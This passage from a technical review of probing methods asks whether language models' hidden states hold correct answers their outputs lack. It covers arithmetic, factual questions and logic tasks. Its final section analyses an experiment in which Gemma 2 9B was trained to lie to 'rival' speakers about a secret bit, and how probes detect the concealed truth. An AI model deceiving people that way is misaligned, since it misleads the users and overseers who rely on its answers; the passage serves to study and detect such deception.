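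Earlier studies compared a probe on $h$ alone with a probe on $B$ alone, which can miss information that $h$ adds to $B$. For example, a word's identity usually determines its part of speech, so a probe on a state that encoded only the exceptions would do worse than a probe on the word, even though the state would supply exactly the information the word lacks. In ELMo, the earlier comparison gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information about the word itself.

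These bits measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen kind of probe can extract. Ordinary mutual information ignores how hard the extraction is, so by that measure an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does. That measure would be useless for arithmetic, because the two numbers already determine their sum and no hidden state could add information about it. A hidden state can, however, make the sum easier for a particular kind of probe to read.

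The choice of $B$ determines which explanation the test excludes. If $B$ is the emitted answer $M$, a state that only repeats $M$ adds nothing. In the worked counting example, knowing $M$ leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the correct count, and the state must reduce that uncertainty to add anything. But a state that also contained the question could reduce it. To exclude both explanations, $B$ must contain both the inputs and $M$.

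### Minimal pairs find inputs that ordinary probes miss

Merin's experiments with minimal pairs show that it is unsafe to leave the inputs out of this test just because an ordinary probe cannot find them at the position of interest. The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models and two Ouro models, which run the same layers up to four times. The prompts came in 137 families, built from 77 word problems. Each family consisted of ten copies of one problem that differed only in the last digit of one number.

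Since a single token differs, any difference between the ten states at the last prompt token comes from that digit. Roughly, the state for question $q$ with digit $d$ is

$$h_{q,d} \approx c_q + v_d,$$

where $c_q$ is the contribution of the rest of the question and $v_d$ that of the digit. Subtracting the family's average removes $c_q$ and leaves $v_d$ minus its average over the ten digits. A probe trained on these differences read the digit in problems it had never seen, with an average accuracy of 0.79–0.88 in three models and 0.92–0.97 across the states of the fourth, Ouro-1.4B. An ordinary probe, which sees $c_q + v_d$ for one prompt at a time, managed only 0.12–0.27, where guessing gives 0.10.

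The digit is hard to read because its effect is small. In Ouro-1.4B, the variation among the ten copies of a problem was 5–7% of the variation between problems, and problems also vary a lot along the directions that encode the digit. More training data helped only partly. With 5,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached an accuracy of 0.19 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.36 in Ouro-1.4B. Merin extended the training set to 45,249 questions for the two larger models, and accuracy reached 0.31 in Ouro-2.6B and 0.52 in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, but no more than 0.29 in that model's other layers. Minimal pairs gave 0.79–0.96 on the same test questions.

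The comparison isn't quite fair to the ordinary probe, because the minimal-pair probe uses all ten versions of a test question. The minimal-pair results show that the digit is present, but the probe cannot decode it from a single new prompt. Subtracting one other version instead of the family average still gave 0.65–0.90.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent. Sun and colleagues' probes did worse on steps that Gemma explained in words, but part of the drop could have come from the more varied text around the sum rather than from a weaker signal.

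A successful probe is also harder to interpret. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 benches and varied either the number or a colour word in it. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the number at the last prompt token with 0.96–1.00 accuracy and the colour with 0.99–1.00. So a probe at the position where the answer begins can read even inputs that the model has no reason to use. Inputs are easy to read in bare additions, because only the numbers vary from prompt to prompt.

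### The copy ceiling

Minimal pairs that vary one digit cannot separate a copied input from a computed result. If $b$ stays at 4 while $a$ varies, each value of $a$ gives one value of $a+b$, so a probe can predict the sum from a copy of $a$. Merin's protocol therefore varies all the operands within a family and compares the state with a baseline that contains only copies of the inputs.

The baseline uses a one-hot code, in which each possible digit has its own coordinate, set to 1 if the digit is present and 0 otherwise. If the state holds only copies of the input digits $a$ and $b$, it equals $f(a) + g(b)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$. Any score a linear probe computes from this state is then also a weighted sum of the one-hot coordinates, so the probe cannot be more accurate than the best linear probe on the one-hot codes. The accuracy of that best probe is the copy ceiling. This is conditional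 probing with the inputs as the baseline.

The ceiling depends heavily on the label. Merin mostly used sums modulo 5, the remainder after division by 5. If all 25 pairs of remainders are equally common, then every value of $(a+b) \bmod 5$ is equally common for any given $a$, and likewise for any given $b$. A logistic probe trained on the one-hot codes therefore learns nothing about the label, and the copy ceiling is 20%, which is chance.

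The hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, by contrast, never wraps around if sums stay below 1,000, so the logistic probe from the 352 + 349 example can find it from copies alone. With enough training data, the copy ceiling for Sun and colleagues' main label would be 100%, so no probe could exceed it. With 560 training sums, the ceiling would be lower, and an experimenter would have to measure it. The units digit, read just before the model writes it, would be a much better target because it wraps around.

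A probe that scores above its copy ceiling shows only that the model has combined its inputs in some way. Merin asked Ouro-1.4B bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?" and probed the last prompt token. The probe for the sum modulo 5 scored 0.37 above its copy ceiling, but the probe for the difference, which the question does not ask for, scored 0.46 above its own. The result for the sum therefore does not show that the model had already added the numbers.

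### The operation swap

If a state contains a generic mixture of $a$ and $b$, a probe may be able to read many combinations of them, including the correct one. A computed result should depend on the operation. Merin wrote pairs of problems that differ only in a phrase, such as "gave her 13 more stickers" versus "took 13 of her stickers". If the model has computed the answer, the sum should be easier to read in the plus version and the difference in the minus version.

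Let $D_+$ be the lead of $a+b$ over $a-b$ on plus problems, and $D_-$ the lead of $a-b$ over $a+b$ on minus problems. The test uses their average,

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}.$$

If the state always favours differences, that preference lowers $D_+$ and raises $D_-$ by the same amount, so it has no effect on $I$.

In the original version, each lead was a difference in probe accuracy above the copy ceiling. It failed on a case where the answer was known. Qwen2.5-7B solved short problems in two steps and wrote the intermediate result $b$, so the state one token before $b$ should certainly have contained that value. Probe accuracy there was 0.25 above the ceiling, which showed that the operands had been combined, but $I$ was only 0.017, below the required 0.05. Merin then found that probes could read four random functions of the two operands with accuracy of 0.99–1.00. The sum and the difference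 were equally easy to read, so neither could have a lead over the other.

The revised version measures how much of the variance in the states each label explains. It first removes the variance that copies of the operands explain. It then groups the states by the label's value and calculates the share of the remaining variance that the group averages explain.

A small example shows why this works where accuracy fails. Let $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 4, and suppose the model is solving addition problems. Its state contains a generic mixture of $a$ and $b$, with a separate direction of length 1 for each of the 25 pairs. It also contains a direction of length ½ for each of the five values of $(a+b) \bmod 5$, as it would if the model had computed the sum.

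The pair directions have a variance of 0.96, of which copies of $a$ and $b$ explain 0.32. The other 0.64 is split equally between $a+b$, $a-b$, $a+2b$ and $a-2b$, all modulo 5, with 0.16 each. The sum directions add another $0.8 \times \tfrac14 = 0.20$, all from $a+b$, so the total variance left after removing the copies is 0.84.

| Measure | $a+b$ | $a-b$ | Lead of $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0 |
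| Share of variance, pair directions only | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Share of variance, pair and sum directions | 43% | 19% | 0.24 |

A linear probe can decode any label from the pair directions, so it reaches 100% accuracy for both combinations whether or not the model has computed the sum. The variance shares differ only if the sum directions are present. If minus problems mirror plus problems, $I$ is 0.24.

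Merin divides $I$ by $N$, the average share of the label that each version of the problem needs. Here $N$ is 0.43 and the ratio is 0.56. To pass, the ratio must be at least 0.30, both leads must be positive, and the confidence interval for $I$ must lie above zero. The 0.30 threshold comes from 420 sets of synthetic states that contained copies and generic mixtures but no computed result. The largest ratio among them was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up. In the worked example, the sum directions would need a length of about 0.29 to reach this threshold.

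This version passed two new checks, with ratios of 0.65 just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote a result and 0.48 just before Mistral-7B did. None of 420 new synthetic sets passed. Three tokens before the models wrote the result, the states favoured the difference on both kinds of problem and the test was inconclusive. An inconclusive test therefore doesn't show that a value is absent. In small transformers trained from scratch, one of 270 synthetic sets passed. The test also passed at positions where the value was readable but the model did not use it.

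Merin applied the test to word problems with the answer $a+b-c$ or $a-b-c$, where Ouro-1.4B never writes the result of the first step. Just before the last digit of the answer, $a+b$ explained 0.6% of the remaining variance on plus problems and $a-b$ explained 0.4%. On minus problems, $a+b$ explained 0.1% and $a-b$ explained 0.8%. The ratio was 0.63, so the state passes the test, though the signal is tiny. Passing does not prove that the model performed the first step separately. On plus problems, $a+b$ equals the answer plus $c$, so a model that reached the answer another way and kept a copy of $c$ would produce the same result.

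If a model adds 327 and 471 and gets one digit of 798 wrong, its near-miss answer still depends on the operation much as the correct answer does. Before applying the swap to such items, an experimenter would have to remove both the copies and the emitted answer from the states.

### Do models compute sub-answers before the chain of thought?

A disputed claim about multi-step arithmetic shows how much these controls can change the interpretation of a probe. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the models derived no answers while reading the question and instead computed each sub-answer while writing the chain.

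They trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, then tested it on 2,000 others. No arithmetic expression appeared in both sets. They counted a value as derived by the first position where a probe in any layer exceeded 90% accuracy. The table shows the best probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B before and during the chain.

| Value | What it takes to get it | Before the chain | During the chain |
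|---|---|---|---|
| B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2" | copying | 100% | 100% |
| B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" | one addition or subtraction | 50.5% | 100% |
| A in the same problems | two steps | 17.9% | at least 97.4% |
| B when the problem also defines an unneeded C | one step | 47.7% | 100% |
| The unneeded C | one step | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Across nine models, probe accuracy for the one-step sub-answer ranged from 28.9% to 67.4% before the chain and from 95.4% to 100% during it. This rise shows only when a value becomes easy to read, and the accuracy of about 50% before the chain is hard to interpret in either direction.

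Kudo and colleagues suggest that the probe's low accuracy on the unneeded variable may reflect an efficient mechanism that skips unnecessary calculations. But before the chain, the probe was hardly more accurate on B, which the model did need. In Qwen2.5-32B, it was slightly more accurate on the unneeded value, at 64.4% against 62.8%. We would expect such similar scores if the probes were partly working out both values from their operands, but also if the model computed everything it read.

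Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and got somewhat higher accuracy before the chain, 0.64 for the sub-answer and 0.32 for the final answer. The combination of the operands exceeded the copy ceiling by 0.38 at the end of the sub-answer's equation and by 0.14 at the last prompt token. That test alone would suggest that the model computed the sub-answer early, but the operation swap did not confirm this. The states were closer to the difference on both plus and minus problems, only a small part of them changed with the operation, and the result was unclear at both positions.

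A probe accuracy below the 90% threshold also doesn't show that the model lacks a number. At the last prompt token, an ordinary probe read the first operand of the sub-answer with an accuracy of only 0.59, while minimal pairs recovered it perfectly. The threshold would imply that the model lacks a number it had copied from the question. The decoding results therefore don't settle whether the model holds the sub-answer before the chain. Merin's interventions test whether the model uses a sub-answer, which is a separate question.

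Kudo and colleagues also found that when Llama 3.2 3B made a mistake, their probe had often output the correct value at an earlier position. In one example, the correct value was 4 and the model wrote 0. By then the chain had repeated the equation for that value, so the probe could have used the nearby operands.

When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, it got 77.8% of the problems right, and no probe reached the threshold. Kudo and colleagues suggested that when a model fails on a problem, its states are unlikely to represent the sub-answers. Merin at first found the opposite, with probe accuracy of 0.77 on problems the model got wrong and 0.73 on those it got right. But two thirds of the wrong answers came from problems with two subtractions, where the sub-answer was easiest to read. Among problems with the same pair of operations, the probe was 0.04 less accurate on the wrong items (confidence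 interval −0.09 to +0.01). The mix of problem types can therefore change the direction of a comparison between right and wrong items.

### Baselines that see only the prompt

A simpler check is to train a classifier on visible features of the prompt and compare its accuracy with the probe's. This comparison reveals little when the target is the correct answer to a sum, because a calculator would score 100% and any other classifier's score depends on how much arithmetic it can do. The comparison is more useful when the target is whether the model will answer incorrectly, since that can't be read directly from the question. For Gemma's sums, an obvious baseline would check whether the tens digits sum to 9.

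Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes on 784 factual questions with four baselines, which used the question's words, numerical features of its text, its subject and a label for its expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe that predicted whether the model would answer correctly beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points. The lead was 3.0 points on questions about events before the model's training cutoff, but on the obscure questions among these the probe was 2.5 points worse. Accuracy varied by three to six points between test folds, so none of these gaps is strong evidence that either is better. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines.

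On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size does not explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B is larger than both and its probe led by only 5.8 points. An error signal may therefore come mostly from the question in some models but not in others.

Probes also beat text baselines by a wide margin in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song et al., 2026), which tested four models on what a request requires, such as outside information or a calculation. The test included 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a database search, but also states the number that the user asks for. The probes beat the best text baseline by 19.6 to 23.6 points on these requests, so the models' states contain more than surface cues, or at least more than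 word counts or a standard sentence-embedding model can extract. This is still information about the question, and it is little evidence of whether the model has worked out an answer.

Some researchers remove the prompt's features from the hidden states instead of comparing against them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They used 250 questions for each type of reasoning, with each type drawn from a different benchmark, and the probe was 100% accurate at layer 32. When they used regression to remove the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length from the hidden states, accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%). They concluded that the probe had told the three types apart by format alone.

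The drop does not support so strong a conclusion. Each benchmark contained a different type of reasoning, so benchmark and label matched exactly. Removing benchmark identity therefore makes the average state the same for all three labels, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to separate them by. This would have happened even if the model represented the three types of reasoning in completely different ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and they leave a test that removes only option count and response length to future work. They did show that option count cannot fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe remained nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options.

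The same mistake is easy to make with near-miss errors. Suppose the state in the worked counting example contains the correct count $Y$, separate from the emitted count $M$. Subtracting the average state for each value of $M$ leaves only $Y - M$ in the direction that held $Y$. This difference is 0, +1 or −1 whether the list has 4 words or 14, so a probe for the correct count would fall to about chance even though the model had counted perfectly. Conditional probing avoids this because it gives $M$ to both probes and leaves the states unchanged.

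## Testing whether the output probabilities already contain the correct answer

A baseline that includes only the emitted answer leaves out the scores the model gave to other candidates. In a near miss, the correct digit may have the second-highest score. If so, a probe that finds this digit adds nothing to what the scores already contain.

### Building an output baseline

Suppose that for the first digit of 352 + 349, a model gives 6 a probability of 0.55, 7 a probability of 0.43 and the other eight digits 0.02 between them, so it writes 6. If its probabilities are calibrated, digits with a probability of 0.43 are correct 43% of the time. On problems like this one, the model would be wrong 45% of the time, and the second most probable digit would be correct in 0.43/0.45 = 96% of those errors. A probe that found the correct digit in 90% of the errors would do worse than always choosing the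 second most probable digit.

This comparison is unfair to the probe, because the person reading the scores knows which answers are wrong. With yes-or-no questions, looking only at errors is instead unfair to the output baseline. If a model answers "yes" whenever its logit margin is positive, the margin is positive on every error where the correct answer is "no" and negative on every error where it is "yes". Among the errors, the margin ranks every "yes" item below every "no" item, so its AUROC is 0 even if it is highly informative overall. A fair test scores the probe and the output baseline on all items and fits both to the same training data.

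If a model's ten digit probabilities are calibrated together on a random sample of problems, no rule that uses only these probabilities can beat choosing the most probable digit. Wen and colleagues' probe did beat it, since correcting 32% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and making 2% of its right ones wrong would raise accuracy from 86% to about 89%. So either Qwen's hidden states contain information that its digit probabilities lack, or the probabilities are miscalibrated. Training a classifier on the ten probabilities could distinguish between these explanations.

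Output scores can help much more in recovering the correct answer when the test set is balanced. Gemma 2 2B got about 1% of its sums wrong, so each wrong answer is about 95 times as likely as each right one to enter a set with equal numbers of both. If Gemma is calibrated, the sums where it gives its top digit a probability of 0.9 are wrong 10% of the time in a random sample but about 91% of the time in the balanced set. The best rule for the balanced set would switch to the runner-up whenever the top probability is below about 0.99. This rule needs no hidden states, and a probe on Sun and colleagues' sums would have to beat its accuracy.

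The experimenter must also choose which scores to include, because the first token's score may not be enough when the answer has several tokens. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) ranked a model's choices of software tool by their risk of error, using how clearly the internal state favoured one tool over its second choice. The margin between the probabilities of the full tool names did about as well as this internal measure on all four models, while the first-token margin did worse on three. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the comparison could have missed small differences.

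A baseline for sums should use only the scores of the ten digits, because the other scores can carry information about the question that plays no part in choosing between digits. The vocabulary normally has many more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so the full list of logits determines the rescaled last state, and no linear probe on that state could beat a linear probe on all the logits. Even a short list of scores can reveal a lot. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked image models whether a picture contained a certain object and trained probes to name the object's colour from the output scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the top two scores gave an accuracy of 0.14, and guessing among eight colours gives 0.12. With about as many scores as the model has layers, accuracy reached 0.84, almost the same as for the best hidden state.

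### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues compared a probe with the output scores of Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. They used 30 patterns of argument, each written out on 20 topics, and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Each of the 600 arguments appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, usually a switch between positive and negative. They trained logistic probes on 29 patterns and tested them on the remaining one, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

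The logit margin (the score for YES minus the score for NO) was positive on all 1,200 items, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. True conclusions still tended to have larger margins than false ones, so the margin had an AUROC of 0.89. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy to 81% by moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9, a value they fitted on 29 patterns and tested on the thirtieth. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were true.

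Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the ranking of items by margin stayed similar (rank correlation 0.79). Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The margin's AUROC changed much less than accuracy did.

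Changing the threshold cannot fix every failure. When the labels were arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a margin AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. It ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, so the output scores still contained the answer, but recovering it would have required reversing the sign of the margin.

Counting would need an offset for each possible number instead of a single threshold. When Qwen 2.5 32B continued its answer to a list of 11 words, it gave the wrong second digit, 2, a probability of 0.885, leaving at most 0.115 for the correct digit, 1. If the probability of 1 is consistently higher for lists of 11 than for lists of 12, offsets fitted to the output scores could separate the two lengths even though Qwen answers 12 to both. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe would have to beat this baseline to show that the hidden state contains more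 information about the count than the output scores.

### Three reasons for answers at chance

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to explain why a model's answers carry no information. If both have a high AUROC, the model is miscalibrated, and a new threshold can fix its answers. If the probe has a high AUROC but the margin is near 0.5, the model conceals the answer, meaning its hidden states contain it but its YES and NO scores do not. If both are near 0.5, linear probes have found no answer to recover. The table shows their results for the logic questions and for a second task with mazes.

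| Task | Model | Model's own accuracy | Margin, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic | Qwen3-4B | 93% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic | Qwen3-8B | 85% | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Short mazes | Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Long mazes | Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the logic questions, the smallest model is mostly miscalibrated, and the probe's lead over the margin almost disappears in the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model scores below the 4-billion-parameter model because 113 of its free-form answers contain neither YES nor NO. It scores 94% when its answers are read from the margin with a fitted threshold.

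The probe's remaining lead over the 4-billion-parameter model is small but real, with 95.0% of items correct against the model's 93.2%. The probe gave the correct answer on 63% of the 82 items that the model got wrong, or about 52. Given the overall scores, it must also have been wrong on about 30 items that the model got right.

Part of the probe's success on the logic questions does not depend on logic, because a false conclusion can sound odd even to someone who has not read the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a probe on the complete questions. The difference was largest for false conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom. On these, the probe without premises reached 0.592 and the probe with premises reached 0.915.

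The mazes are designed to remove such cues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. Each candidate answer is a proposed final position. Every false candidate is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false candidates have exactly the same distribution. A probe given only the candidate scored 0.500.

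This design also controls for copies of the question, which gave sums their high copy ceiling. If each path appears once with its own endpoint and once with another path's, a linear probe that reads only separate copies of the path and the candidate gives true and false items the same average score, so it has little or no basis for separating them. The probe's 0.704 on paths of two or three moves is therefore good evidence that the model had compared the path with the candidate. The comparison shows only weakly in the model's output scores. But many of the false endpoints are not near misses. For a path that ends at (−3, 2), a false candidate of (1, −1) has the wrong sign in both coordinates, so a rough sense of where the ant went would be enough to reject it.

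On paths of four to six moves, the probe and the margin both performed close to chance. This is a useful check on the method because it shows the probe does not detect a hidden answer every time the model fails.

### Visible features of a written answer

When a model writes its own conclusion, the text itself can show whether the conclusion is correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and trained a classifier to predict correctness from ten visible features, such as length, format and completeness. When keyword matching determined correctness, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.870 and hidden-state probes reached 0.856. When two AI judges provided the labels, the classifier beat the probes by 12 to 13 points on the 4-billion-parameter model. Visible features predicted correctness because these models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions.

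The number a model writes can help predict whether its answer is wrong, even when wrong and right answers have the same length and format, as the sums 745 and 645 do. Qwen 2.5 32B often replaces an odd count with an even one, so an answer of 12 is probably wrong more often than an answer of 13. A baseline for counting errors should therefore include both the model's written number and its scores.

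### Near misses in factual questions

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) uses "near miss" differently, to mean a question that a model gets wrong without answer options but right as multiple choice. The model must pick the correct option in at least three of four orderings of the options. Rana asked four models 2,256 questions whose answers were countries, cities, languages or sports. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of the wrong answers in the three larger models and 6% in Llama 3.2 1B. The 6% is barely above chance, since a model choosing at random each time would pass the multiple-choice test on 5% of questions.

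To see whether hidden states distinguish near misses from real gaps in knowledge, Rana averaged the states of all questions to which a model gave the same answer. The average for Argentina, for example, includes every training question that the model answered with "Argentina", correctly or not. For each wrong answer, Rana then ranked these averages by their distance from the question's state, at the layer where the model's own answer first becomes easy to read. The right answer's average typically ranked first or second in near misses, but it ranked between fourth and eighth in the other errors.

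This rank separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. The right answer's rank in the output probabilities did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.82, and slightly better in three of the four models. The model's confidence in its own reply was much less informative, at 0.49 to 0.66. Confidence is a poor substitute for the runner-up's score because it does not indicate which other answer came close.

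Output rank should do well here largely because of how the test is designed. If the multiple-choice options leave out the model's own wrong answer, a right answer that came second will usually rank first among them. Rana also compared the two ranks separately, so the result does not rule out that the hidden state adds something to the output rank.

In factual errors generally, the correct answer often ranks far below second place. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked up the rank of the correct answer's first token whenever one of 16 models answered wrongly. On average, it was in the top five in 29% of errors and below the top fifty in 41%. A probe that recovered most of these answers could not be simply picking the second-ranked first token. When the answer is a digit, there are only ten candidates, so the correct one cannot rank that low.

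Sok and colleagues also found information that first-token scores don't capture. They gave models the first token of the correct answer and, separately, a wrong first token that fitted the same type of answer and had a similar initial probability. In four models, the continuation was more confident after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. This test requires access to the output probabilities but not to hidden states. But in Llama 3.1 8B, when the model's own answer began with the wrong character, starting with the correct character led to a more confident continuation than the model's own start only 40% of the time.

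### What remains of hidden knowledge

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argue that models can encode the correct answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one. They trained probes to detect errors from the hidden state at the part of a reply that contains the answer. On trivia questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best output-based score. On mathematics, the gap was wider for Mistral (0.92 versus 0.71) than for Llama (0.95 versus 0.89). However, probes applied to a different dataset from the one they were trained on rarely did better than the output scores. Much of their lead therefore comes from signals specific to the kind of question they were trained on.

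They then had the models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. In some groups of questions, this was 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than using the model's usual answer, a random choice or a majority vote. But wrong answers were at least about as common as the correct one in these groups, so methods that depend on how often the model gives an answer were bound to do badly. The same selection effect gives the logit margin an AUROC of 0 among errors. The probe also improved accuracy on all three full datasets, which the choice of groups cannot explain.

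Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by testing how well a score ranks all the candidate answers to a question, whether or not the model's usual answer was right. Their measure $K$ is the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus with a name similar to a BMW engine's. Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's output probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

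Their output baseline is stronger than most. It includes the probability of each answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's verdict when asked whether the answer is correct. The verdict was the best of the three in every setting, and the probe's relative lead over it averaged 40%. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

A badly placed threshold cannot explain this gap, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores does not change their order. Offsets that differ between answers could matter if, for example, a model gives "BMW" a high probability for almost any question about vehicles. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labelled answers to 2,000 questions but used the three output scores without any fitting. A classifier trained on those scores with the same labels would be a fairer comparison and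 might narrow the gap.

The best evidence against the runner-up explanation comes from correct answers that the models never gave. In 9% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one when Gekhman and colleagues added it to the sampled answers. In most of these cases, the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01. However, the probe may have learned to favour names in the database's form, because its correct training examples matched the database's name for the answer exactly, while its incorrect ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which produces more unusual text. The added answer is always in the database's form. This would not easily explain the full result, since the probe also had to rank the added answer above the model's usual wrong answer, which is often a well-formed name too.

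In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) also found that hidden states had an advantage over a simpler output score. When a model's usual answer to a factual question was wrong, they checked whether any of five further samples was right. In two of three models, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted this better than the uncertainty of the first answer token did. The probe was not better than this uncertainty in any of the models at distinguishing errors that the model repeated consistently from errors that varied between samples.

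The practical gain is much smaller than a 40% gap suggests. On Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the models' usual answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy to 22.3%, and using the probe to choose raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. When the answer is a single digit, the correct one is always among the ten candidates, so a probe that finds it has to be compared with the model's scores for all ten digits.

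## Choosing test items on which the explanations disagree

If a model gets every test item right, the correct answer $Y$ and the emitted answer $M$ are the same label. For any probe $g$, hidden states $h_n$ and measure of error $L$, we then have

$$\sum_n L\bigl(g(h_n), Y_n\bigr) = \sum_n L\bigl(g(h_n), M_n\bigr).$$

If two labels agree on every training item, training on either one produces the same probe, with the same score on any test where the labels also agree. No statistical analysis of such a test can show which label the probe has learned, however large the sample.

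Wrong answers separate $Y$ from $M$, but they may not separate $Y$ from other things a probe could read. The table shows three sums for which a model writes 6 as the hundreds digit, and what three probes would output for each.

| Sum | Model writes | Probe reads a stored correct digit | Probe repeats the model's digit | Probe switches digits when the tens digits sum to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 + 349 = 661 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
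| 352 + 346 = 698 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 352 + 349 = 701 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Sums like 312 + 349 cannot distinguish the probes. Wrong answers, such as the one to 352 + 349, rule out repetition, but only correct answers to borderline sums like 352 + 346 rule out switching. A probe that adds the two numbers itself would be right on every sum, so no choice of items can exclude it.

### A game in which the labels agree for allies only

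Jayabahu studied aliased labels in a game about a secret bit. The prompt states the bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns new letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the letter the model should write does not by itself reveal the bit.

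After reinforcement learning on this game, Gemma 2 9B lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu trained logistic probes to read the true bit from the state just before the answer. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while probes fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same states.

A score of 0.006 might suggest that the model had somehow turned the truth upside down internally, but the labels alone could produce it. Let $T$ be the true bit and $A$ the bit that the model should report. On ally trials $A = T$, so a probe for $T$ and a probe for $A$ are one probe with one score $s$. On rival trials $A = 1 - T$. Take a random rival trial with $T=1$ and another with $T=0$, and call their scores $s_1$ and $s_0$. Then

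$$\mathrm{AUROC}_T = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_A = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0).$$

The two AUROCs sum to 1 because either one score is higher or the two tie. A truth probe that scores 0.006 on rival trials therefore scores 0.994 as a probe for the prescribed answer. The sum is 1 for any model and any layer, so it is not evidence about what the model represents.

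Which label a probe follows outside its training data can depend on small details of the fit. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B various instructions to deceive rivals and compared a probe refitted for each instruction with one fitted only once. For one instruction, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The layer also mattered in Gemma, where the probes fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials by the truth in earlier layers and reversed the order only in later ones.

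Fitting on both kinds of trial solves this problem, but the mixed probes also had more training trials, 700 compared with about 350 for the ally probes. More ally trials would still not have favored $T$ over $A$, but without a comparison at equal size we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore also tested prompts that gave the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The bit depends on which queue is longer and on whether the rule asks for more or fewer. A linear probe cannot compute the bit from these two facts if the model holds them separately. In a Gemma model with instructions to lie, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the probe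 could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is much better evidence that the model had computed the bit. But in a repeat of the experiment the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed.

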